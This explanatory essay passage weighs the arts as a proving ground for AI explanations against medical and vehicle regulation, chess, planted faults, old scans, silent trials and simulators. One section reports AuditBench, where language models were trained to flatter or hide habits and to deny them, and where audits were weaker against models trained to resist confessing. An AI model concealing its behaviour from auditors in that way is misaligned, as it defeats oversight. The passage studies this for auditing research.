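In *Explaining the Arts*, a paper for the first XAIxArts workshop, Clemens (2023) proposes fitting the explanation to the person by choosing between words, numbers, pictures and perhaps sound or touch according to how much they know about AI and the art form. In earlier work on music production, Clemens and colleagues had found that novices were enthusiastic about an AI assistant, while experts worried about their creative autonomy. The paper includes a chart of which medium suits whom, but Clemens says its choices are "not grounded in data".

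Expertise mattered in the experiment with 220 physicians, but not in a way that a chart for artists would have predicted. When the AI's advice was right, boxes worked better than comparison images for non-radiologists only if the AI reported high confidence, and for radiologists only if it reported low confidence. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, however, step-by-step reasoning worked better than the list of diagnoses for both general and specialised radiologists. Designers in medicine can therefore follow the arts in asking who the user is, but they will have to work out for themselves which explanations suit which users.

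The arts also draw attention to timing, because performers need feedback at once. After the first workshop, Bryan-Kinns thought that XAI research often overlooks time. Medical evidence also suggests that timing matters, but it doesn't always favour speed. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians more before they had formed a hypothesis than afterwards. By contrast, Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's.

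Some designs deliberately slow people down, for example by making them wait for the explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an earlier study found that such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more of the AI's correct advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A forced pause could be fatal in a car, but it may be worth having in a radiology department. It would ruin a live performance, and artists who tested it would probably reject it.

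The most promising lesson is to let people change the input and see what happens, as musicians do with the two pads of the melody generator. Johnson notes that letting users explore their own hypotheses has shown promise in research on AI-assisted decisions. This approach also addresses a weakness of heat maps, which show where a model is responding but not what it is responding to. Clinicians who saw a biased model highlight a patient's bones had to guess that it was reacting to age. They would have had much less to guess if they could have made the patient look 20 years younger and seen the pneumonia score fall sharply.

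This is harder to build than it sounds. The biased model worked from the X-ray, so changing the date of birth on a form would have had no effect. The software would have to generate a convincing X-ray of the same patient at a younger age. The age control in the heart model of Cetin and colleagues failed at this kind of task, making no visible change to the scan. StylEx, which was used on faces and pets before medical images, comes closer, but a panel of experts had to work out what its changes meant.

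Exploring a model also takes time, which a doctor on a night shift doesn't have. In medicine, the musician's closest counterparts are probably the people who vet a tool before a hospital buys it and the clinicians learning to use it. They want to know how the model behaves in general, and they can repeat experiments freely because no patient is waiting for the result. A hospital could give its radiologists an afternoon with the model and a set of old scans, and ask them to make it fail.

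## What evidence do medical and vehicle regulators ask for?

Regulators of medical devices and vehicles mainly want evidence that a product is safe and does what its maker claims. They don't generally require the product to explain each decision, but if safe use depends on an explanation, the maker has to show that the explanation works in that product and for the people who will use it. Spending an afternoon trying to make a diagnostic model fail may help a hospital decide whether to buy it, but the manufacturer normally has permission to sell it by then.

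### The right patients and the right users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a medical device by its intended use, which covers the device's purpose, its patients and its operators. The heart model of Cetin and colleagues did much worse on a second type of MRI, so its good results on the first would not support a claim that it works on both. Results on folk tunes would be even further from the intended use.

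The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts agreed on ten principles, published in Britain as the MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021). Under these principles, developers should test a device on data that represent the intended patients, keep those data separate from the training data, and test under clinically relevant conditions. The seventh principle concerns the performance of the clinician and the AI together. If a device displays heat maps, its developers should therefore test it with clinicians looking at the maps.

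The three regulators added guidance on openness in the FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024). Its meaning of "transparency" is close to the broad meaning of "explanation" that Bryan-Kinns prefers. Transparency covers a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. Explainability is the narrower matter of whether a person can understand that logic. The FDA (2024) says the purpose is to give everyone who deals with the device, including those who pay for it, information that could affect patients' risks and outcomes. A manufacturer could achieve much of this with a clear leaflet stating who took part in the tests and how often the device missed a tumour.

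The FDA's most detailed advice on AI devices is a 67-page draft from January 2025 on managing them throughout their lifecycle. It covers risks, data and the user interface, and gives examples of what to submit (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* highlights the FDA's expectation that developers will validate performance across representative populations and watch for deterioration after launch. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*), and an FDA agenda places the final version on its "B-list", the lower of its two priority levels. Guidance of this kind is not binding even when final.

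To claim that its heat maps help radiologists reject wrong diagnoses, a manufacturer would need a study in which radiologists similar to the intended users read scans from patients similar to the intended ones, some with the maps and some without. The AI would have to be wrong often enough for a difference to show. A study of musicians would not support the claim, because its users, material and errors are too different. A manufacturer that makes no such claim needs less evidence, but it still has to consider whether the maps could mislead someone.

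### Does validation make explanation unnecessary?

Some researchers think regulators should not ask for explanations at all. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that current methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. One reason is that people looking at a heat map tend to assume the model used the same features they would have looked for themselves. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough validation on data from both the developers' own hospital and elsewhere, and they warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

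*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) notes that many of the AI devices the FDA has cleared or approved are black boxes. It argues that a rule requiring explanations would in practice mean adding a second model to explain the first, with no guarantee that its explanations are faithful. *“Just” accuracy?* discusses the philosopher Alex London's view that accurate tools serve patients better than intelligible ones. London points out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work.

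Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that nobody has to choose between evaluation and explanation. They think thorough evaluation should be the default, with the need for explanation decided separately for each tool. Software that speeds up image reconstruction may not need to explain anything, while a tool that predicts complications may need to if doctors are supposed to weigh its reasons. They also reject the comparison with drugs, because medicine already expects users of complicated equipment to know something about how it works and fails. Only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, for example.

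Their best argument is that an entry in a patient's record has a fixed meaning, unlike a patch of pixels. If a model's explanation singles out blood glucose, a doctor can ask whether glucose makes sense as a reason. This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations helped most when people could easily check them. The argument does not justify heat maps, which helped only slightly, if at all, against the biased models in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, also found that explanations in cancer imaging were unstable and lacked sufficient clinical validation.

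Accuracy may not be enough either. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that when an AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources, fairness requires an explanation. A patient who doesn't get a bed has an interest in knowing why, even if the model is usually right. This is a serious argument for explanation, but it concerns what hospitals owe patients, which an experiment with musicians could not settle.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations can't replace validation, and they report that Ghassemi and colleagues see some use for explanations in examining a model's general behaviour. Cinà and colleagues add that, before any trial, developers can look at what drives a model and discard it if the reasons are clinically implausible, which avoids testing it on patients. Work in the arts could help developers choose a method for that inspection,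 but they would still have to show that it finds faults in medical models, for example by planting a hospital's marker in some scans and checking whether the method reveals it.

### How a safety case works

For vehicles, the evidence is often a safety case, a written argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one broad claim, for example, that a driverless taxi is acceptably safe on one city's streets in daylight. The developers break this claim into narrower ones until they can support each with a test, an analysis or a record. They also state their assumptions so that a reviewer can challenge them.

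The ISO 26262 standard deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor that triggers the brakes. Developers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. Higher ratings bring stricter requirements, and developers have to produce a safety case.

ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a malfunction. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Developers look for conditions that could cause such errors, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and for foreseeable misuse. An explanation that made drivers trust the car too much would fall under the standard.

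ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, builds on both standards for AI in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements specific to the AI, suitable data, testing, monitoring after release and an argument that ties these together. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, is built around the safety case. It lists many topics for developers to address, lets them choose the technology and calls for independent assessment.

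None of the four standards has a general requirement to explain individual decisions, though ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a property that may support the safety argument. The standards are voluntary in themselves. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, while in the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards.

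An explanation can still matter in a safety case. Suppose a car marks a hazard on the windscreen when it asks the driver to take over. The manufacturer's claim that this helps drivers avoid a crash depends on several other claims.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the arts could offer |
|---|---|---|
| The symbol marks what the car reacted to | Faithfulness tests on the car's own software | Test procedures |
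| It appears soon enough | Timing measurements in the car | Ways to measure delay |
| Drivers notice and understand it | Trials with ordinary drivers | Design ideas |
| They take over more safely than without it | A comparison in a simulator, then on a track | Little |
| A wrong symbol does not make matters worse | Deliberate errors in a simulator | Types of error to try |

ISO 26262 accepts a test of 20 people as evidence that drivers can usually avoid harm, provided all 20 succeed. By the formula in the RAND report, this result supports a success rate of at least 85% with 95% confidence. A carmaker can afford to test 20 drivers in a simulator, so it has little reason to rely on tests with musicians instead.

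Explanations that only engineers see may also need supporting evidence. If engineers argue that a driving model has no dangerous shortcuts because heat maps revealed none, their argument depends on the maps being able to reveal such shortcuts. ISO 26262 has rules for software tools that could fail to detect an error, and heat maps used this way would arguably fall under them. Developers can sometimes cite a tool's past record, but only if people used it for the same purpose under comparable conditions, so years of successful use on paintings would not qualify.

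### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring explanations, but it applies differently to medical devices and vehicles. Its duties for high-risk systems apply directly to AI medical devices that need an independent assessment, as most diagnostic software does, because Annex I lists medical device law in Section A. Vehicle law is in Section B, so hardly any of those duties apply directly to vehicles, but lawmakers must take them into account when they write new vehicle rules.

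The main transparency duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires providers to make a high-risk system clear enough for its deployers, such as hospitals, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The phrase "where applicable" seems to allow a device without that ability, provided that hospitals can still interpret its output and use it appropriately.

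Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system. They must be able to interpret and override its output, and stay alert to over-reliance on it. An explanation might help with all of this, but the experiments with clinicians show that it might also encourage over-reliance, so a provider can't assume that adding one satisfies the article.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It covers decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring, credit or emergency patient triage. Software that analyses medical scans usually counts as high-risk because it is regulated as a medical device, not because it is listed in the annex, so the right does not normally apply. Where the right does apply, the explanation must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, which a heat map alone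 would not do.

Evidently artistic work gets much lighter treatment under the European Commission's *Article 50*. People who use AI to make a deep fake, which is realistic content that could pass as authentic, must disclose that it is artificial. In an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, they need only disclose that such content exists, in a way that does not spoil the work. A film-maker might do this with a short notice at the start. A new folk tune would not normally be a deep fake, but the provider of the generator must mark its output so that software can recognise it as artificial.

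| | AI that reads medical scans | AI that drives a car | Deep fake in an artistic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Articles 13 and 14 apply directly? | Yes, if high-risk | No | No |
| What must people learn? | How to interpret and use the output | Whatever vehicle rules require | That the content is artificial |
| When does the duty apply? | From 2 August 2028 | Depends on vehicle rules | Since 2 August 2026 |

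The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates, postponing the duties for AI in regulated products by a year. High-risk systems in the third annex must comply from 2 December 2027. A device model already on the market before its deadline need not meet the new duties until its design changes significantly. The Commission may also limit some duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where device law gives equal protection.

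Medical devices may also move to Section B, where vehicles already are, but the change is not yet law. The Commission proposed it in December 2025, while keeping the power to add specific AI requirements later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The European Parliament's health committee backed a revised version on 3 December 2026 that kept most of the original, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in independent testing, but the concern is reasonable.

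The law requires a hospital supplier to document accuracy, limits and oversight, whereas an artist may only have to disclose that AI was involved. This difference matters for the test-bed claim because complying with the rules for art produces almost nothing that a device maker could put in its regulatory file.

### A reason to run the trial

Drug developers test compounds on cells and animals before giving them to people. The results help developers reject poisonous compounds, choose a starting dose and persuade a regulator to allow a small first trial, but they do not show that the drug works in patients. Cinà and colleagues note that the success rate of drug trials is "notoriously low", even though candidates have usually done well in the laboratory.

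Studies in the arts could play a similar part for explanations. A team with ten possible displays can't easily ask radiologists to try them all. It might instead let musicians try audible and visual versions, discard the ones nobody can follow and take two into a study with clinicians. In the file for the finished device, the team could cite the music study to explain why it chose those two, and the clinical study as evidence that one of them works.

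Comparing arts studies to drug tests overstates the case for the arts in one respect. Regulators require many standard laboratory tests for drugs, partly because an animal's liver has much in common with a patient's. No regulator requires a music study, and a device maker could skip it and go straight to testing on old scans.

An explanation method's failure in the arts may be more useful to a device maker than its success. If a heat-map method fails the randomisation test on a painting classifier, anyone planning to use it on X-rays should run the same test on the X-ray model before recruiting any radiologists.

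## Are there better proving grounds than the arts?

Researchers try out explanation methods on games, on models with deliberately planted faults, on old scans and in driving simulators, none of which puts anyone in danger. People who argue for the arts usually compare them instead with a working hospital or a public road, where failure can kill. The arts are worth choosing as a test-bed only if they offer something the other safe options don't.

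### Chess and the fruit fly

Geneticists learned much of what they know about heredity from *Drosophila*, a fruit fly that breeds fast and is easy to keep. In 1965, the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended spending expensive computer time on chess by calling it the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) follows the comparison through the next four decades. The claim for chess closely resembles the one for the arts, and Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, called chess a "test-bed".

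In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell wrote that a chess program should make good moves for the right reasons, because they hoped to learn how people think. The programs that won instead used minimax, which lists possible moves and replies, scores each resulting position and works backwards, assuming that both players choose what is best for them. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black's replies lead to scores of +3 or −1 for White, and after the second, to +1 or 0. Black would choose the reply that leads to −1 after the first move and 0 after the second, so White should play the second.

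Minimax was easy to program and played better as computers got faster. Chess also had ratings and tournaments, so progress was easy to demonstrate. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely gave up on programs that considered only the most promising moves, as people do. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second. Human players rarely look more than a move or two ahead, so researchers learned little about human thought from the victory. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, complained that it was as if geneticists had spent their time racing their insects and ended up with "very fast fruit flies".

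Ensmenger blames the way minimax came to define the game, not chess itself. The same could happen with explanations if researchers compete on a score that is easy to calculate, because they may raise the score without making anything clearer. Some music generators already have nearly perfect interpretability scores but controls that hardly work. The arts have no tournament to push everyone in one direction, but that also makes it harder to tell whether a method is improving.

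### Teaching grandmasters

Chess has been a better place to test explanations than the arts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the activity inside its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach people those concepts.

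AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step. Here z⁺ stands for the network's internal numbers in the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those in a worse one. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. They also kept the weights as small as possible overall, which sets most of them to zero. Such a list stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases, though it doesn't come with a name.

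The team used example positions to teach each candidate concept to an early version of AlphaZero, and this stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent those concepts better than human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

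| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. One puzzle depended on a bishop move that provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen, but the pawn's advance has weakened the king's defences enough for a queen sacrifice to work.

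Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since four people is a small sample and the players may have learned only to look for strange moves. No comparison group of grandmasters studied other AlphaZero games. The team did make that comparison with the early version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

Even so, learning would be hard to measure as clearly in the arts. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because a concept's usefulness is easier to judge in chess than in medicine. But their study counted an answer as correct only if it matched what AlphaZero would have played, so the scores measure agreement with the AI. Clinicians also need to notice when an AI is wrong. Researchers could study this safely in chess by giving players advice from a program that sometimes blunders.

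### Faults planted on purpose

Chess has right answers for moves, but not for explanations. Researchers can create a right explanation by planting a cause and checking whether an explanation method finds it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heat maps, argues that real photographs have no well-defined right explanation, because a model may rely on cues that no person would think of. It therefore uses coloured circles, squares and triangles placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so that only the shape indicates the answer.

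Music can have planted answers too. Pati, Gururani and Lerch (2020), in *dMelodies*, built a collection of two-bar tunes from nine independent choices. There are 12 keynotes, 3 octaves, 3 scales, 28 rhythms for each bar and 2 directions for each of four chords:

12 × 3 × 3 × 28 × 28 × 2⁴ = 1,354,752 melodies

Pati and colleagues tried three methods for separating such properties without labels. The separation scores were similar to those on a comparable set of simple images, but while all three methods rebuilt the images well, two struggled to rebuild even 40% of the music correctly. They admit that the tunes do not adequately reflect real music, so building known answers into the material means giving up much of what makes it art.

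Tests with planted answers have exposed a serious weakness in heat maps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 9,600 photographs to tell cats from dogs. In one version, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, which made it a useful clue. In another they put it on half of each, which made it useless, and in a third they left it out.

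The first group of networks used the watermark as a clue. Their accuracy score, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on similar pictures but fell to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer a useful clue. A good heat map should have highlighted the watermark much more for these networks than for the others, but the maps from five popular methods did not. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps marked that area, while its usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps even highlighted the watermark for networks trained only on pictures without one, much as a simple edge detector does.

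This casts doubt on a well-known success, because the methods Clark and colleagues tested included the one Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on the horse photographs, with the same settings. The original conclusion still stands, since cutting out the source tag and pasting it elsewhere confirmed it. But the heat map alone would have been poor evidence. A hospital that relies on a heat map to find a marker in the corner of its X-rays should do the same cutting and pasting.

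Researchers plant behaviours in language models as well. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering everyone or giving only positive feedback to staff of the AI company Anthropic, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at the habit. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts by chatting with the trained model and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the trained model to continue.

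Tools that read a model's internal activity did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that tests that plant a behaviour in only one way could create false confidence.

The planted answer can be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the AuditBench models before using them, and only seven showed their planted habit both in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

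Success with planted faults may not carry over to natural ones either. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviour from ordinary use and ran experiments to find its causes. Google's Gemma model, for example, misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused most of the errors.

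Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading the model's internal activity gave the agent no advantage over reading the conversation alone, though all three had helped in earlier work on planted behaviour. They suggest that a planted habit shows up inside the model as a topic that doesn't belong in the conversation, while a natural cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The agent's task also differed from the earlier ones, which may account for some of the failure. Still, the tools stopped helping when they were moved from one set of language models to another, and music and medicine are much further apart than those two sets.

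### Old scans, silent trials and simulators

Medicine has harmless tests of its own. *Attention Without Grounding*, for instance, checks heat maps on chest X-rays that hospitals took years ago or have already dealt with.

This 2026 paper tests vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It measures whether each map overlaps an abnormality marked by radiologists more than it overlaps boxes placed elsewhere, and how much of the map falls inside the abnormality's outline. It also hides each of the X-ray's 256 patches in turn to see whether the highlighted ones affect the answer. Every vision-language model failed at least one of these three checks, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all. The tests put no patient at risk and used the kind of image a hospital would use.

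Researchers can also use old records to test people, as Jabbour and colleagues did when they asked clinicians to judge written cases. Simulated patients, like the mannequin in the simulated intensive care unit, add some of the pressure of real work. Neither method can show that patients would do better. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI for Alzheimer's disease, makes this point about a study that compared AI with clinicians on simulated cases.

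In a silent trial, the AI runs on current patients, but the people treating them never see its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. For six months, software predicted how long each of 1,052 heart admissions would last and stored the predictions for researchers to compare with the actual stays. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British trial of AI for chest X-rays whose results went into a safety case.

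Silent trials reveal problems that tests on old records can miss. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* notes that these trials include the hospital's real mix of patients and variation in how staff take scans. They still usually need an ethics review, and there is little agreement on how to run them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 relevant studies from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines. Lana Tikhomirov, one of the researchers, calls the lack of guidance "concerning" in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

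Silent trials can't fully test explanations because nobody uses the output. The software could store a heat map with each prediction, and researchers could test whether the maps stay faithful as new patients arrive. They could also show the stored cases to clinicians after the patients had gone home. But to find out whether an explanation changes treatment, they eventually have to show it to a clinician who is treating a patient.

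Driving researchers can replay recorded journeys, as Song and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues did when they tested whether driving models' stated reasons matched their paths. If the model brakes where the original driver kept going, the recording can't show whether the car behind would have stopped. A simulator can calculate that car's response, and a person using it can take over too late and crash without injury. But the person knows the crash isn't real, and may take more risks or pay less attention than on a road.

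### What only the arts supply

Tests on old or simulated cases are a serious problem for the test-bed claim because they carry little or no risk and are already in the right domain. A team that wants to know whether its heat maps work on chest X-rays can test them on downloaded X-rays, without first having to show that paintings are similar enough. This avoids most of the extrapolator's circle, leaving the smaller gap between old or simulated cases and live ones.

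The table compares the options. "Ground truth" refers to the AI's output, except in the row for planted answers, where it also covers the explanation. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Proving ground | Ground truth | Real users | Cost of failure | Similarity to medicine or driving | Ease of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arts | Rare | Yes, doing their own work | A spoiled piece or concert | Low, apart from live timing | Easy, but copyright can be a problem |
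| Games | Strong | Yes | A lost game | Low | Easy, except for top players |
| Planted answers | Strong, once checked | Usually none | None | Depends on the material | Very easy |
| Past patient records | Good, but diagnoses can be wrong | Clinicians can judge old cases | Possible loss of privacy | High | Easy for public collections, harder for others |
| Simulated patients | Set by the designers | Clinicians, but not treating anyone | None | Fairly high | Limited by clinicians' time |
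| Silent trials | Good, once outcomes are known | None | Very low | Very high for data, none for use | Needs a hospital and usually ethics review |
| Driving simulators | Strong | Drivers, but in no danger | None | Fairly high | Easy for simple ones, costly for realistic ones |
| Replayed drives | Good until the car leaves the recorded path | None | None | High for data, none for use | Easy for public recordings |

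Most of the advantages that could be claimed for the arts are available elsewhere. These advantages are willing experts, less private data, real-time interaction, public audiences and open-ended goals. World chess champions gave up their time for AlphaZero's puzzles, and hundreds of clinicians have taken part in experiments with explanations. Games and invented pictures involve hardly any private data, and they avoid the arts' disputes over copyright. Driving simulators provide real-time interaction and involve the kind of decisions that drivers make.

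The comparison is closer when it comes to audiences. Chess matches between people and computers drew crowds long before Deep Blue, but the spectators could not change who won. A concert's success may depend partly on whether the audience can follow what is happening. This could make concerts useful for studying explanations meant for the public, though researchers could also find people to ask in a museum or a shopping centre.

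Of these proving grounds, only the arts have fully open-ended goals. A chess player wants to win, a planted fault has one cause, and a simulated patient has whatever illness the designers chose. A composer may set out to write a gentle tune, hear something harsh and decide it is better. An explanation for that composer has to stay useful as the goal changes, and none of the other proving grounds tests this.

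This is also where the arts differ most from diagnosis and emergency braking, which weakens the case for using them as a test-bed. It matters more in other parts of medicine. Someone with advanced cancer may have to choose between a treatment that offers more months of life and one that leaves them well enough to travel, and may change their mind as they learn what each involves. An AI that helped with this choice would have to explain the options without assuming what the patient wants. Designers of such a tool might learn something from watching a composer at work, but they would still have to test it with patients.
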